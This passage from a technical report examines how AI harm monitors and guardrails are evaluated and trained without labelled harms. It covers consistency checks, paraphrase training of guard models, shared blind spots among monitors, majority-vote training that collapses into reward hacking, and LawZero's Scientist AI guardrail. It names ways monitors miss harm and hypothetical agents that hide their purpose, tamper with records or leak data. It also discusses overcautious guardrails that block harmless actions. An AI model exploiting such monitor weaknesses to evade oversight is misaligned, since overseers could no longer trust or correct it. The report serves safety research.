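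The researchers then ran the ten checks on the questions that resolve by 2028. The average guaranteed profit fell by 15%. Violations of the consequence rule fell by 67% and those of the conditional rule by 15%, but violations of the negation rule rose by 46%. On a second measure, which allows for random variation in the forecasts, the overall improvement was only 4%.

Learning from outcomes therefore made the model somewhat more consistent overall, although it too worsened consistency on one rule. Some improvement is expected because the true probabilities obey every rule, so a forecaster that approaches them must become consistent. However, a forecaster can become consistent without getting closer to the true probabilities.

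Yuan and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. For each question, GPT-5.1 searched the web and gave a probability and its reasoning. Another model wrote related questions: the opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 forecast those too. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and reasoning in a group and produce new probabilities. The training loss gave about equal weight to accuracy on the original questions, consistency within the group, and closeness to GPT-5.1's forecasts.

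They tested this on 1,587 questions that appeared after the smaller model's release. The table compares the full method with several variants. Every figure is a change from GPT-5.1's own forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements. "Totals" covers opposites and sets of alternatives, whose probabilities must add up to 1, and "order" covers cases where one event implies another.

| Method | Brier score | Errors in totals | Errors in order |
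|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No consistency penalty in training | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No access to GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The consistency penalty made the forecasts more consistent but no more accurate. The Brier score improved by about the same amount without the penalty, and the difference was not statistically significant. Training on outcomes and access to GPT-5.1's reasoning seem to account for most of the gain in accuracy.

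The last two rows are closest to the situation of a developer with no record of harm, because neither method learned from outcomes. Both methods removed every inconsistency. Replacing the forecasts with the nearest consistent ones improved accuracy slightly, but asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own answers made them less accurate.

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which moving to the nearest consistent forecasts makes one of them worse. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second event implies the first, so these answers are inconsistent, and the nearest consistent pair is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the correction makes it wrong. The total squared error of the pair still falls, from 0.040 to 0.025, because the second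 forecast improves. But the lower total would be of little use to a developer if the forecast made worse were the probability of a catastrophe.

These results support using consistency checks to find faults in a monitor more than using them as the main training target. The correlations with accuracy come from models that were not trained to pass these checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on the checks could learn to satisfy them without forecasting better. They suggest using an adversary to choose checks the model is likely to fail. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes adding a penalty to a language model's training objective for the profit a bettor could guarantee against it. Andrews makes a similar proposal but says that such penalties should supplement other training signals, because they do not determine which consistent beliefs a model will hold.

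### Two consistent estimates of the same harm

Suppose developers want to know how likely an agent is to cause deaths by breaking into a hospital's computer network. They run the agent 10,000 times in a sandbox with a copy of the network, and it breaks in 1,000 times. This gives a probability of 0.1 for the precursor, the event that must come before the harm. Nobody can die in the sandbox, so the runs don't show how often a break-in would be fatal. Two monitors could give these answers:

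| Question | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Will the agent break in? | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| If it breaks in, will someone die as a result? | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| If it doesn't break in, will someone die from a break-in? | 0 | 0 |
| Will the agent cause a death this way? | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Will the agent avoid causing a death this way? | 0.999 | 0.95 |

Both sets of answers obey every rule. For monitor A, the expected-evidence rule gives 0.01 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.001. For monitor B, it gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.05. A bettor could not make a guaranteed profit from either, yet monitor B's estimate is 50 times monitor A's. If the developers' policy were to stop any agent with a risk above 1%, only monitor B would stop this one.

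Asking more questions about the same events would not resolve the difference, which comes entirely from the probability of death after a break-in. That probability plays the same role as the guess for the unseen last step in the five-state example. Someone who knows how hospitals cope when their computers fail would have to supply it.

### How a precursor limits the risk

Logic does rule out some estimates. A death of this kind cannot happen without a break-in, so the consequence rule gives

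P(death) ≤ P(break-in) = 0.1.

A monitor that put the average risk at 0.2 would be wrong, and the developers could show this without any recorded deaths. They could also build the limit into training by penalising the monitor whenever its average estimate at the start of these runs exceeded the measured frequency of break-ins. The limit does not prevent an estimate of 0, because 0 is below every upper limit.

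Adding another necessary step can lower the limit. If the agent must also take control of medical equipment, and it does so in 2% of the runs in which it breaks in, the risk is at most 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. This would rule out monitor B's estimate of 0.05. Developers can measure both steps in the sandbox, though a rarer step takes more runs to measure accurately.

Precursors are most useful when a log can't show whether the harm happened. If developers knew that none of 10,000 real runs had led to a death, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the risk, far below 10%. But they often wouldn't know this, for example if someone used an agent's instructions for building a weapon months after the log ended. The log can still show how often the agent gave workable instructions.

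The limit also depends on several facts that consistency checks cannot establish:

- **The detector must find the precursors.** If it catches only 80% of break-ins, a measured frequency of 0.1 means a true frequency of 0.125, and the limit rises to match.
- **The harm must really need the precursor.** If the agent could also cause deaths in 1% of the runs without a break-in, the limit on the total risk becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109.
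- **The tests must resemble real use.** If the agent breaks in more often after deployment than it did in the sandbox, the measured frequency no longer limits the risk.

Even when all of this holds, the limit applies to the average over runs. Before a break-in, the risk cannot exceed the chance that one will happen. A monitor matters most once the agent has broken in, but the precursor then has a probability of 1, so the consequence rule allows any estimate from 0 to 1.

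## Agreement between paraphrases and between monitors

Developers can use the rules of logic to compare a monitor's answers to different questions. They can also check whether answers to the same question agree when they reword the case, repeat the agent's run or show the case to several monitors. Requiring agreement corrects mistakes that appear in only some of the answers, but not mistakes that all of them share, which are likely when a kind of harm is new to every monitor.

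### Training a monitor to ignore wording

Pinneri and Louizos, whose guard model gave two polite refusals very different safety scores, tried to remove this sensitivity from six guard models. Pinneri and Louizos trained each one as follows:

1. Take a chatbot's reply and have a language model write several paraphrases of it.
2. Ask the same language model whether each paraphrase keeps the original meaning, and discard those that do not.
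3. Score the remaining versions with the guard model and combine the scores into one target.
4. Adjust the guard model to reduce the average gap between its scores and the target.

None of these steps uses a label for harm. Using the average score as the target in step 3 caused the drift towards "safe" described at the start of the report, so the researchers chose a more cautious target. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, they set the target at the 25th percentile of the scores, among the less safe majority. If a few score much less safe, they use the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, they use the 40th.

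Before training, rewording a reply often reversed a guard model's verdict if the model had rated the reply ambiguous or clearly unsafe. Depending on the model, 24% to 83% of replies rated ambiguous had at least one paraphrase with a different verdict, and 36% to 75% of replies rated clearly unsafe had at least one paraphrase that the same model rated safe. Less than 1% of replies rated clearly safe had a paraphrase rated unsafe.

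The table shows the effect of training with the cautious target. The flip rate is the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict, averaged over replies that the model first rated clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a set of replies that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

| Guard model | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
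|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

Consistency improved much more than accuracy. After training, ShieldGemma 2B had the lowest flip rate of the six but was still wrong on about half of the replies. Before training, LLaMA Guard 8B gave safety scores of 0.94 and 0.90 to two versions of a claim that women avoid computer science because it is hard and not worth the effort. A paraphrase check would have passed this pair, although both scores were far too high. After training they fell to 0.44 and 0.40, presumably because of what the model learned from other replies, since the two scores already agreed.

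The models were trained on text from ToxiGen, a dataset about prejudice against minority groups, and their gain in accuracy carried over to BeaverTails, which covers a wider range of harms. But the experiment does not show whether training helped them detect new kinds of harm, because the guard models had already learned about harm from labelled examples and the researchers did not test them on a kind of harm missing from those examples.

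They tested new styles of writing, such as legal language and pirate talk. For replies first rated clearly unsafe, the flip rate fell in all six models, in one of them from 85% to 27%. For replies first rated clearly safe, it rose in three of the six.

Step 2 is another weak point. When the researchers tested their judge on a standard set of sentence pairs, about a third of the pairs it accepted fell below their own threshold for similar meaning. A stricter setting raised its precision from 64% to 92%, but the judge then accepted only 6.5% of the true paraphrases. Bad paraphrases could make a harm monitor less accurate. For example, "delete the old backups" and "delete the backups" look alike, but training a monitor to score them equally would make it less sensitive to the difference.

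Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, took more care over this. They reworded users' requests to software agents but required file names, amounts and quoted text to stay unchanged, then had two language models and a person check the results. They tested 19 guards, which decide whether to allow an agent's next action, on 1,220 recorded steps. To measure random variation, they also made a version of each request that differed only in its spacing.

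Rewording the request in English had little effect. It changed each general-purpose model's verdict at most 1.4 percentage points more often than changing the spacing did. For the four guards built for agents, the average difference was between 1.3 and 3.5 points. These newer guards may therefore have less to gain from paraphrase training, although the researchers reworded only the request, not the agent's actions.

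The strongest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request. A guard that ignores the request will pass any test that only rewords it. Ignoring the request did no damage on this benchmark, but it would matter if the same action were harmless for one user's purpose and harmful for another's.

### Consistency training against sycophancy and jailbreaks

Researchers have used the same idea to make chatbots themselves safer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) start with a plain request and a "wrapped" version of it. The wrapping may be a user's wrong opinion or a jailbreak, which is text designed to trick a model into answering a request it would normally refuse. They compared two ways of training a model to ignore the wrapping:

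- **Matching the answer.** The model answers the plain request, and the researchers train it to give that answer to the wrapped one.
- **Matching the activations.** They train the model so that its internal activations on the wrapped request stay close to those on the plain one.

Both methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, but matching the answer worked much better against jailbreaks than training on activations. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the share of successful attacks on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%. Across two benchmarks, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after matching the answer and 38.1% of the time after training on activations. But matching the answer also made the model refuse more harmless questions that looked dangerous. The model answered 75.5% of these, compared with 88.3% for the model trained on activations.

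The jailbreak training set contained only requests that the model had refused when asked plainly. Irpan and colleagues filtered the data this way because consistency training can also make a model consistently unsafe. If a model does not recognise a plain request as dangerous, training it to match its answer to that request would teach it to help however the request is worded. The filter ensures that the answers being matched are refusals, but it requires a person or system that can tell good answers from bad ones.

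A developer could train a harm monitor in a similar way, for example to give a command the same score with or without the agent's unsupported claim that a manager approved it. This would make such claims less likely to change a correct score. It would not help if the monitor already rated a harmful command as safe without the claim.

### Which errors does a vote remove?

Suppose a monitor reads five paraphrases of each harmful case and misses the harm in each with probability 0.2. If the errors are independent, a majority vote misses the harm only when at least three of the five readings do:

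10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058.

Taking a majority vote across paraphrases lowers the miss rate from 20% to 5.8%. Ideally, training the monitor to match the majority would give it that lower rate from a single reading. But if the misses all come from one blind spot, such as a type of attack that the monitor fails to detect in any wording, the miss rate stays at 20% even with the vote.

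Real monitors probably make both kinds of error. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful cases however they are worded, and each reading of any other harmful case has an independent one-in-nine chance of missing it. The miss rate for a single reading is again 20%. A vote over five paraphrases lowers it to 11%, but adding more paraphrases can't lower it below 10%.

Paraphrases keep the meaning of the original, so they are most useful for catching errors caused by wording. A monitor that has never learned why a harmless-looking sequence of laboratory orders is dangerous will probably miss the danger however the orders are described.

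### Monitors that share blind spots

Using several different monitors might help, if they fail on different cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much depends on this. If two monitors have miss rates m₁ and m₂, the probability that both miss the same harmful case is

m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With miss rates of 20%, two independent monitors both miss 4% of cases. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 8.8%, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 20%.

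The researchers measured such correlations with 15 language models that judged whether claims were true. They counted how often two models accepted the same false claim, which corresponds to two monitors both calling a harmful action safe. They compared the models' written answers with probes trained on labelled claims, after adjusting the answers so that both methods accepted equally many claims. Pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims in their written answers, compared with 9.1% for one type of probe. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 compared with 0.25), so the improvement came from greater accuracy.

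Combining models from different developers helped less than the drop in correlation would suggest. With the same type of probe, the average correlation fell from 0.36 for two models from the same family to 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

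Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so the figures may be worse than they would be on clearer questions.

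Stronger models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve.

Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. If both accept only the false statement, they have also made the same mistake, but without labels their answers can't be distinguished from correct ones.

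Training for consistency makes this check less informative. For probes trained on only one claim from each pair, contradictions revealed between 20% and 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset and type of probe. For probes trained on both claims, the range was 5% to 77%. Training on both claims made probes contradict themselves less often, so more of their remaining errors were consistent ones that the check could not find.

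### When failed runs resemble one another

Developers can also run an agent several times on the same task and treat disagreement between the runs as a warning. Comparing a robot's successive plans, by contrast, looks for disagreement within one run. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, August 2026) tested the use of repeated runs with five language models on four sets of tasks, including customer service for an airline and a telecoms company. For each task, the researchers recorded one main run and three more with some randomness. A separate model judged whether each extra run reached the same outcome as the main one.

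The share of matching outcomes often predicted success, with an AUROC of 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks. But for GPT-4o-mini on the telecoms tasks, the AUROC was 0.342, which is worse than guessing. That agent succeeded only 11% of the time, so the judge was mostly comparing one failure with another.

This can reverse the ranking. Suppose every task has an 11% chance of success, and all failures of a task end in the same way. A failed run would then match about 89% of the other runs and a successful run only about 11%, so higher agreement would indicate failure.

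The estimate for GPT-4o-mini is imprecise because it is based on only 12 successful runs. But the problem was specific to agreement, since asking the same model whether its own run had succeeded gave an AUROC of 0.85 on the same tasks. If an agent leaked private data in almost every run, its runs would also agree with one another, and a monitor that treated agreement as a sign of safety would rate them safest.

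### Training a model on its own majority vote

In majority-vote training, a model answers each question many times, and the developers reward every answer that matches the most common one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, using 32 answers to each maths problem and no answer key.

The training worked very well at first. The model's accuracy roughly doubled at its peak on all three training sets, and on two of them its best performance on new problems was about as good as that of a model trained on the correct answers. On the third, harder set, however, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which sharply raised its reward because its answers now agreed.

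*Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a similar collapse, in which a model reasoned correctly about a problem but then gave "0" as its final answer to match the consensus. Its method uses the majority answer to a reworded question as the target for the original, and vice versa. This made training more stable, whereas only adding the reworded questions to the training data did not solve the problem. The method still does not rule out collapse, because a model that always answered "0" would match both majority answers.

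Training can also fail on a single question. Suppose a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. With enough samples, A wins the vote, and training pushes its share towards 100%. The model's accuracy then rises from 60% towards 100% if A is right, but falls from 40% towards zero if B is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that this sharpening is common to the methods that reward a model for its own confidence or agreement. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every such method, although training on small datasets avoided the collapse.

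The outcome of majority-vote training depended heavily on what the model already knew. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model that specialised in maths stayed stable during long training of this kind, and only on maths problems.

Majority-vote training can correct answers on which the majority was wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the correction comes from other questions. Each training step updates the model on hundreds of questions at once. If the wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out, and the correct votes determine the overall change.

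To test this, they reversed some of the rewards based on correct answers and measured whether the training step still pointed the same way. A score of 1 means the same direction as with correct rewards, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative score means a partly opposite one. Reversing about 20% of the rewards at random left the score at about 1. Reversing the same share by penalising the longest correct answers and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones lowered it to 0.29, and reversing about 31% this way made it negative.

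A monitor's errors about an unfamiliar harm are likely to be systematic. If it does not understand why copying model weights is dangerous, it will make the same mistake in every case that involves copying them. Wilson and colleagues also expect majority-vote training to fail where errors are shared, as with common misconceptions.

Even on maths, training a model on correct answers worked better than training it on its own votes. After 20 training steps, the majority of 64 answers was right on 84.5% of test problems for the model trained on correct answers and on 77.2% for the one trained on its own votes. The starting model had scored 74.7%.

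Majority-vote training could destroy useful information in a harm monitor. Suppose a monitor answers "harmful" 30% of the time for a new kind of attack and 1% of the time for routine actions. Asking it repeatedly would reveal the difference, and a developer could send the attack to a human reviewer. But a majority vote over 32 answers would label the attack safe about 99% of the time. Training on those votes would push both rates towards zero, and the monitor would then treat the attack as routine.

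The usual remedies bring in outside information. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. *TRUER* (2026) describes a second model, trained on a limited number of labels, that can replace a wrong majority answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes giving more weight to answers that pass an external check, and reports that the majority is wrong much more often on harder questions. For an unprecedented harm, developers would first have to find labels for it or checks that can detect it.

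### Estimating error rates without an answer key

When two monitors disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), three evaluators judged the same 2,160 agent runs, and each pair agreed on only 56% to 78% of them. With at least three monitors and some assumptions, we can estimate how often each monitor is wrong without knowing any of the right answers.

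The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the best-known method in 1979. They assumed that each judge has fixed error rates and that the judges' errors are independent once the right answer is known. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains how to apply the method to language models by repeating two steps until the estimates stop changing. The first step uses the current estimates of the error rates to calculate how likely each possible answer is for each item. The second uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates.

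A simple case can be solved by hand. Suppose monitors A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and that each is equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases. Two monitors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A and B agree with probability

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The developer sees only how often they agree. Write a for a monitor's accuracy and e = 2a − 1 for its edge over guessing. For any two monitors, multiplying their edges gives 2 × agreement − 1:

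| Pair | Agreement | Product of edges |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| A and C | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| B and C | 0.62 | 0.24 |

To find the edge of A, multiply the two products that include A and divide by the one that does not:

e(A)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

This gives e(A) = 0.8, so A's accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives edges of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, so their accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7. With only two monitors, there would be one equation for two unknown accuracies, and many pairs of accuracies would fit.

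The calculation has a second solution, because −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 give the same products. In that solution, the monitors are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. As with the sign of a Contrast-Consistent Search probe, someone has to decide which solution is correct, usually by assuming that most monitors do better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the solution that agrees with the majority vote.

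Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extended the approach to a single model that receives three kinds of information about each case. The three must be independent once the right answer is known, but the method does not assume a particular formula for how the data arise. It can also train the model. For a software agent, the three might be its messages, its commands and the network traffic. These would not be independent if the agent hid its purpose in all of them at once. Steinhardt and Liang also explain why some assumption is unavoidable. Nobody observes the right answers, so without an assumption they could be anything.

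### What happens when the errors are shared

A shared blind spot makes the estimates too high. Suppose A, B and C all make the same mistake on 10% of cases, and on the rest they keep their original accuracies and err independently. Their true accuracies fall to 81%, 72% and 63%. But because they now agree more often, the calculation gives 90%, 83% and 74%, which is higher than before for B and C.

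Gorbett and colleagues found this problem in real data. They used the Dawid–Skene method to calculate a supposed upper limit on the errors that two models shared, but on film reviews most pairs of models exceeded it. Kohli tried using the method to combine the nine judges' votes. It and other weighting schemes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges.

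Better calculations cannot remove this limitation, because two models produce the same record whether they agree on the right answer or a wrong one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes that, when judges give numerical scores, neither their scores nor their disagreements can reveal an error common to all of them without an external anchor or further assumptions.

The assumption that monitors are equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases is also doubtful. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that in 60–65% of their errors, its three best judges accepted a wrong answer. The full Dawid–Skene method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of case, but only if the data contain both.

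### Agreement on a harmless log

Suppose now that every case in a log is harmless, and that A, B and C raise false alarms on 10%, 20% and 30% of cases, independently of one another. A and B agree when both raise an alarm or neither does, which has the probability

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74.

The other two pairs agree 66% and 62% of the time. These figures match those in the table, so the calculation again gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. These are the monitors' correct accuracies on harmless cases. But a developer who assumed the monitors were equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases would also conclude that A catches 90% of harmful actions, even though the log would be the same if A caught none.

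The general formula shows why. Let π be the share of harmful cases, f a monitor's false-alarm rate and t its detection rate, the share of harmful cases it catches. If the monitors' errors are independent within each kind of case, the probability that A and B both raise an alarm is

(1 − π) · f(A) · f(B) + π · t(A) · t(B).

When π is 0, the detection rates disappear from the formula, so any detection rate from 0 to 100% fits the log equally well, no matter how many monitors there are or how long the log is.

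A few harmful cases would hardly change this. Suppose one case in 10,000 is harmful, and two monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 10% and a detection rate of 80%. The harmful cases then create a correlation of only about 0.0005 between the monitors' alarms, whereas Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of about 0.3 between models' errors. Even a slight correlation between false alarms, perhaps because both monitors flag the same harmless command, would easily hide the effect of the harmful cases.

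Developers can measure detection rates directly by staging harmful cases. Suppose monitors A and B each miss 20 of 100 staged attacks. If their errors were independent, about four attacks would escape both. If 15 escape both, the monitors share a blind spot, and the developers can examine those 15 to find out what it is. The result applies only to attacks like the ones they staged.

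## The Scientist AI proposal for a harm-predicting guardrail

When a log contains only harmless cases, comparing monitors with one another can't show how often any of them would catch a harmful case. The Scientist AI proposal tries to fill that gap with general knowledge of the world. Its main component, the Predictor, is a neural network that would estimate the probability that any statement, such as "this action will lead to someone's death", is true. A guardrail would use these estimates to decide whether to block an action or withhold an answer.

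The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, which is developing the system, in Montreal in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero has $40 million in philanthropic funding. The Scientist AI proposal is probably the most ambitious attempt to estimate unseen harms through coherent beliefs. Its training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a prior (beliefs held before seeing the data) on the data by the rules of probability.

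### Choosing a cautious theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out how to use a posterior to limit the risk of harm. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories of the world all fit the data equally well. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows who. A majority vote could miss a danger that only this member predicts. The committee's highest harm estimate can't be too low, because it is at least as high as the right theory's estimate.

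Real theories are not equally plausible, so the researchers weight them:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × probability of the data under the theory.

If the observations are independent and come from an unchanging process, a developer can multiply each theory's posterior weight by the harm probability it predicts, then use the theory with the largest product. With enough data, that theory's harm probability is at least as high as the true one. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

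An agent that learns as it goes produces data of a less convenient kind. For that case the researchers keep a set of plausible theories:

1. List the theories from the highest posterior weight to the lowest.
2. Keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it.
3. Use the highest harm probability that any of the kept theories predicts.

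If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate never falls below the true risk, however long the system runs. This holds because, when the data come from the true theory, the chance that its posterior weight ever drops below δ times its prior weight is at most δ.

Both results require the true theory to have a prior weight above zero. The product rule's result also requires the theories to predict different observations. Theories that disagree only about a catastrophe nobody has seen do not meet that condition, so only the set rule has a proof that covers unprecedented harms.

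### Three theories and one harmless log

Return to the agent that breaks into a hospital's network, and suppose its next action would shut down the hospital's computers. The developers have tested this many times on a copy of the network, where nobody can die. Three theories fit those runs equally well:

| Theory of what a shutdown does | Chance of a death | Prior weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
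| Staff switch to paper records | 0.01% | 90% | 0.009% |
| Some treatments are delayed | 1% | 9% | 0.09% |
| Critical equipment stops working | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |

The theories make the same predictions about the test runs, so their posterior weights equal their prior weights after any number of runs. The posterior average of the risk, which is the sum of the products, is 0.6%. The product rule would pick the third theory, under which the risk is 50%.

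The set rule's estimate depends on α. At α = 0.2 it keeps only the first theory and estimates 0.01%, at 0.05 it adds the second and estimates 1%, and at 0.005 it keeps all three and estimates 50%. For a 95% guarantee in case the third theory is true, the developers would need α below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

Suppose they had given the third theory a prior weight of 0.01% instead of 1%, and added the difference to the first theory's weight. With the same log, the average would fall to 0.1%, and the product rule would pick the second theory, with a risk of 1%.

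The cautious estimate can be far too high. If staff really can switch to paper, 50% is 5,000 times the true probability. Lowering α also admits stranger theories, and each added theory can raise the estimate but never lower it. If α is low enough, some odd theory will predict disaster from almost anything the agent might do. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who shows the agent harmless ways to act.

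They also consider two theories that differ over whether harm means that something bad happened or that someone recorded it. The data cannot distinguish these theories as long as the records are correct. A small enough α would probably keep both in the set, so if the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

### An exploding slot machine

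Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and each reward varies randomly around that average. If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so pursuing high rewards conflicts with safety. The agent starts each episode with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists and has up to 25 turns.

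The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail setting. With α close to 0, the set rule rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the set rule did about as well as a guardrail that used the posterior average, though sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The product rule was about as cautious as the set rule with a low α.

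The proof applies only at the cautious end of this range. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. When α was large, the set rule usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

Even a guardrail given the true theory still allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with a risk of up to 10%. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% risk of death, has a 93% chance of dying.

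In the experiment, the guardrail never had an explosion in its data, because an explosion ended the episode and the agent's beliefs started afresh in the next one. It could still predict explosions because the researchers had built in the limit and the way rewards arise, so it only had to learn from ordinary rewards which features produce them. The researchers don't stress this, but it matters for unprecedented harms. A harm monitor could also predict catastrophes missing from its data if its developers already knew how ordinary events turn into catastrophes.

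### One query through the Scientist AI

The slot machine example has 1,024 theories, which a computer can check one by one. The Scientist AI would have to work with theories of the whole world, written in ordinary language, mathematics and code. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* describes what such a system would need.

In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether three steps, X, Y and Z, would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The baseline risk and the figures for the explanation below are invented to complete the example.

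1. Before training, LawZero would sort the data into facts and claims. A measured yield from a laboratory counts as a fact. A forum post saying that the recipe works becomes "this person wrote in 2021 that the recipe works", which is true even if the recipe fails. Whether it works remains an open question for the Predictor.
2. The Predictor estimates the probability that the user's statement is true, either directly, in one pass through the network, or with the help of the next step.
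3. A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that bear on the answer, such as "step Y destroys the active ingredient". Suppose the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.4, and gives the recipe a 0.1 chance of success if it is true and 0.85 if it is false. The average is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.55. The full system would average over several sets of such statements.
4. The guardrail asks the Predictor how likely a designated harm is if the system releases the answer of 55%, and how likely it is if the system says nothing. Suppose these probabilities are 30% and 1%.
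5. The guardrail compares the two. If the difference reaches a threshold, the system returns "no prediction".

The comparison uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Here the excess is

ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.01/0.99) = −0.85 + 4.60 = 3.75,

so releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by about 42. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold it.

Log-odds respond to relative changes in small risks. An action that raises the risk from one in ten million to one in a million has an excess of 2.3, and the same threshold would block it. An action that raises it from 30% to 35% has an excess of only 0.23 and would go ahead. The safety paper raises very small probabilities to a fixed floor to avoid infinite values. If the floor were one in a million, the first action would show no excess risk, so the choice of floor matters a lot for rare catastrophes.

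The averaging in step 3 is the expected-evidence rule for forecasts. If the Predictor's direct answer were 20%, it would conflict with the 55% implied by its answers about step Y, and training should reduce the conflict. Coherence alone is not enough, because the training loss must be zero only when every answer matches the posterior, which depends on the prior and the data. With both fixed, only one set of answers meets this requirement, so the problem is identified. The prior serves the same purpose as anchors in other methods.

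LawZero has not published a finished algorithm for this. The safety paper states requirements for the training loss and for sorting facts and claims, but leaves the construction of both to others or later work.

### What the safety theorem proves

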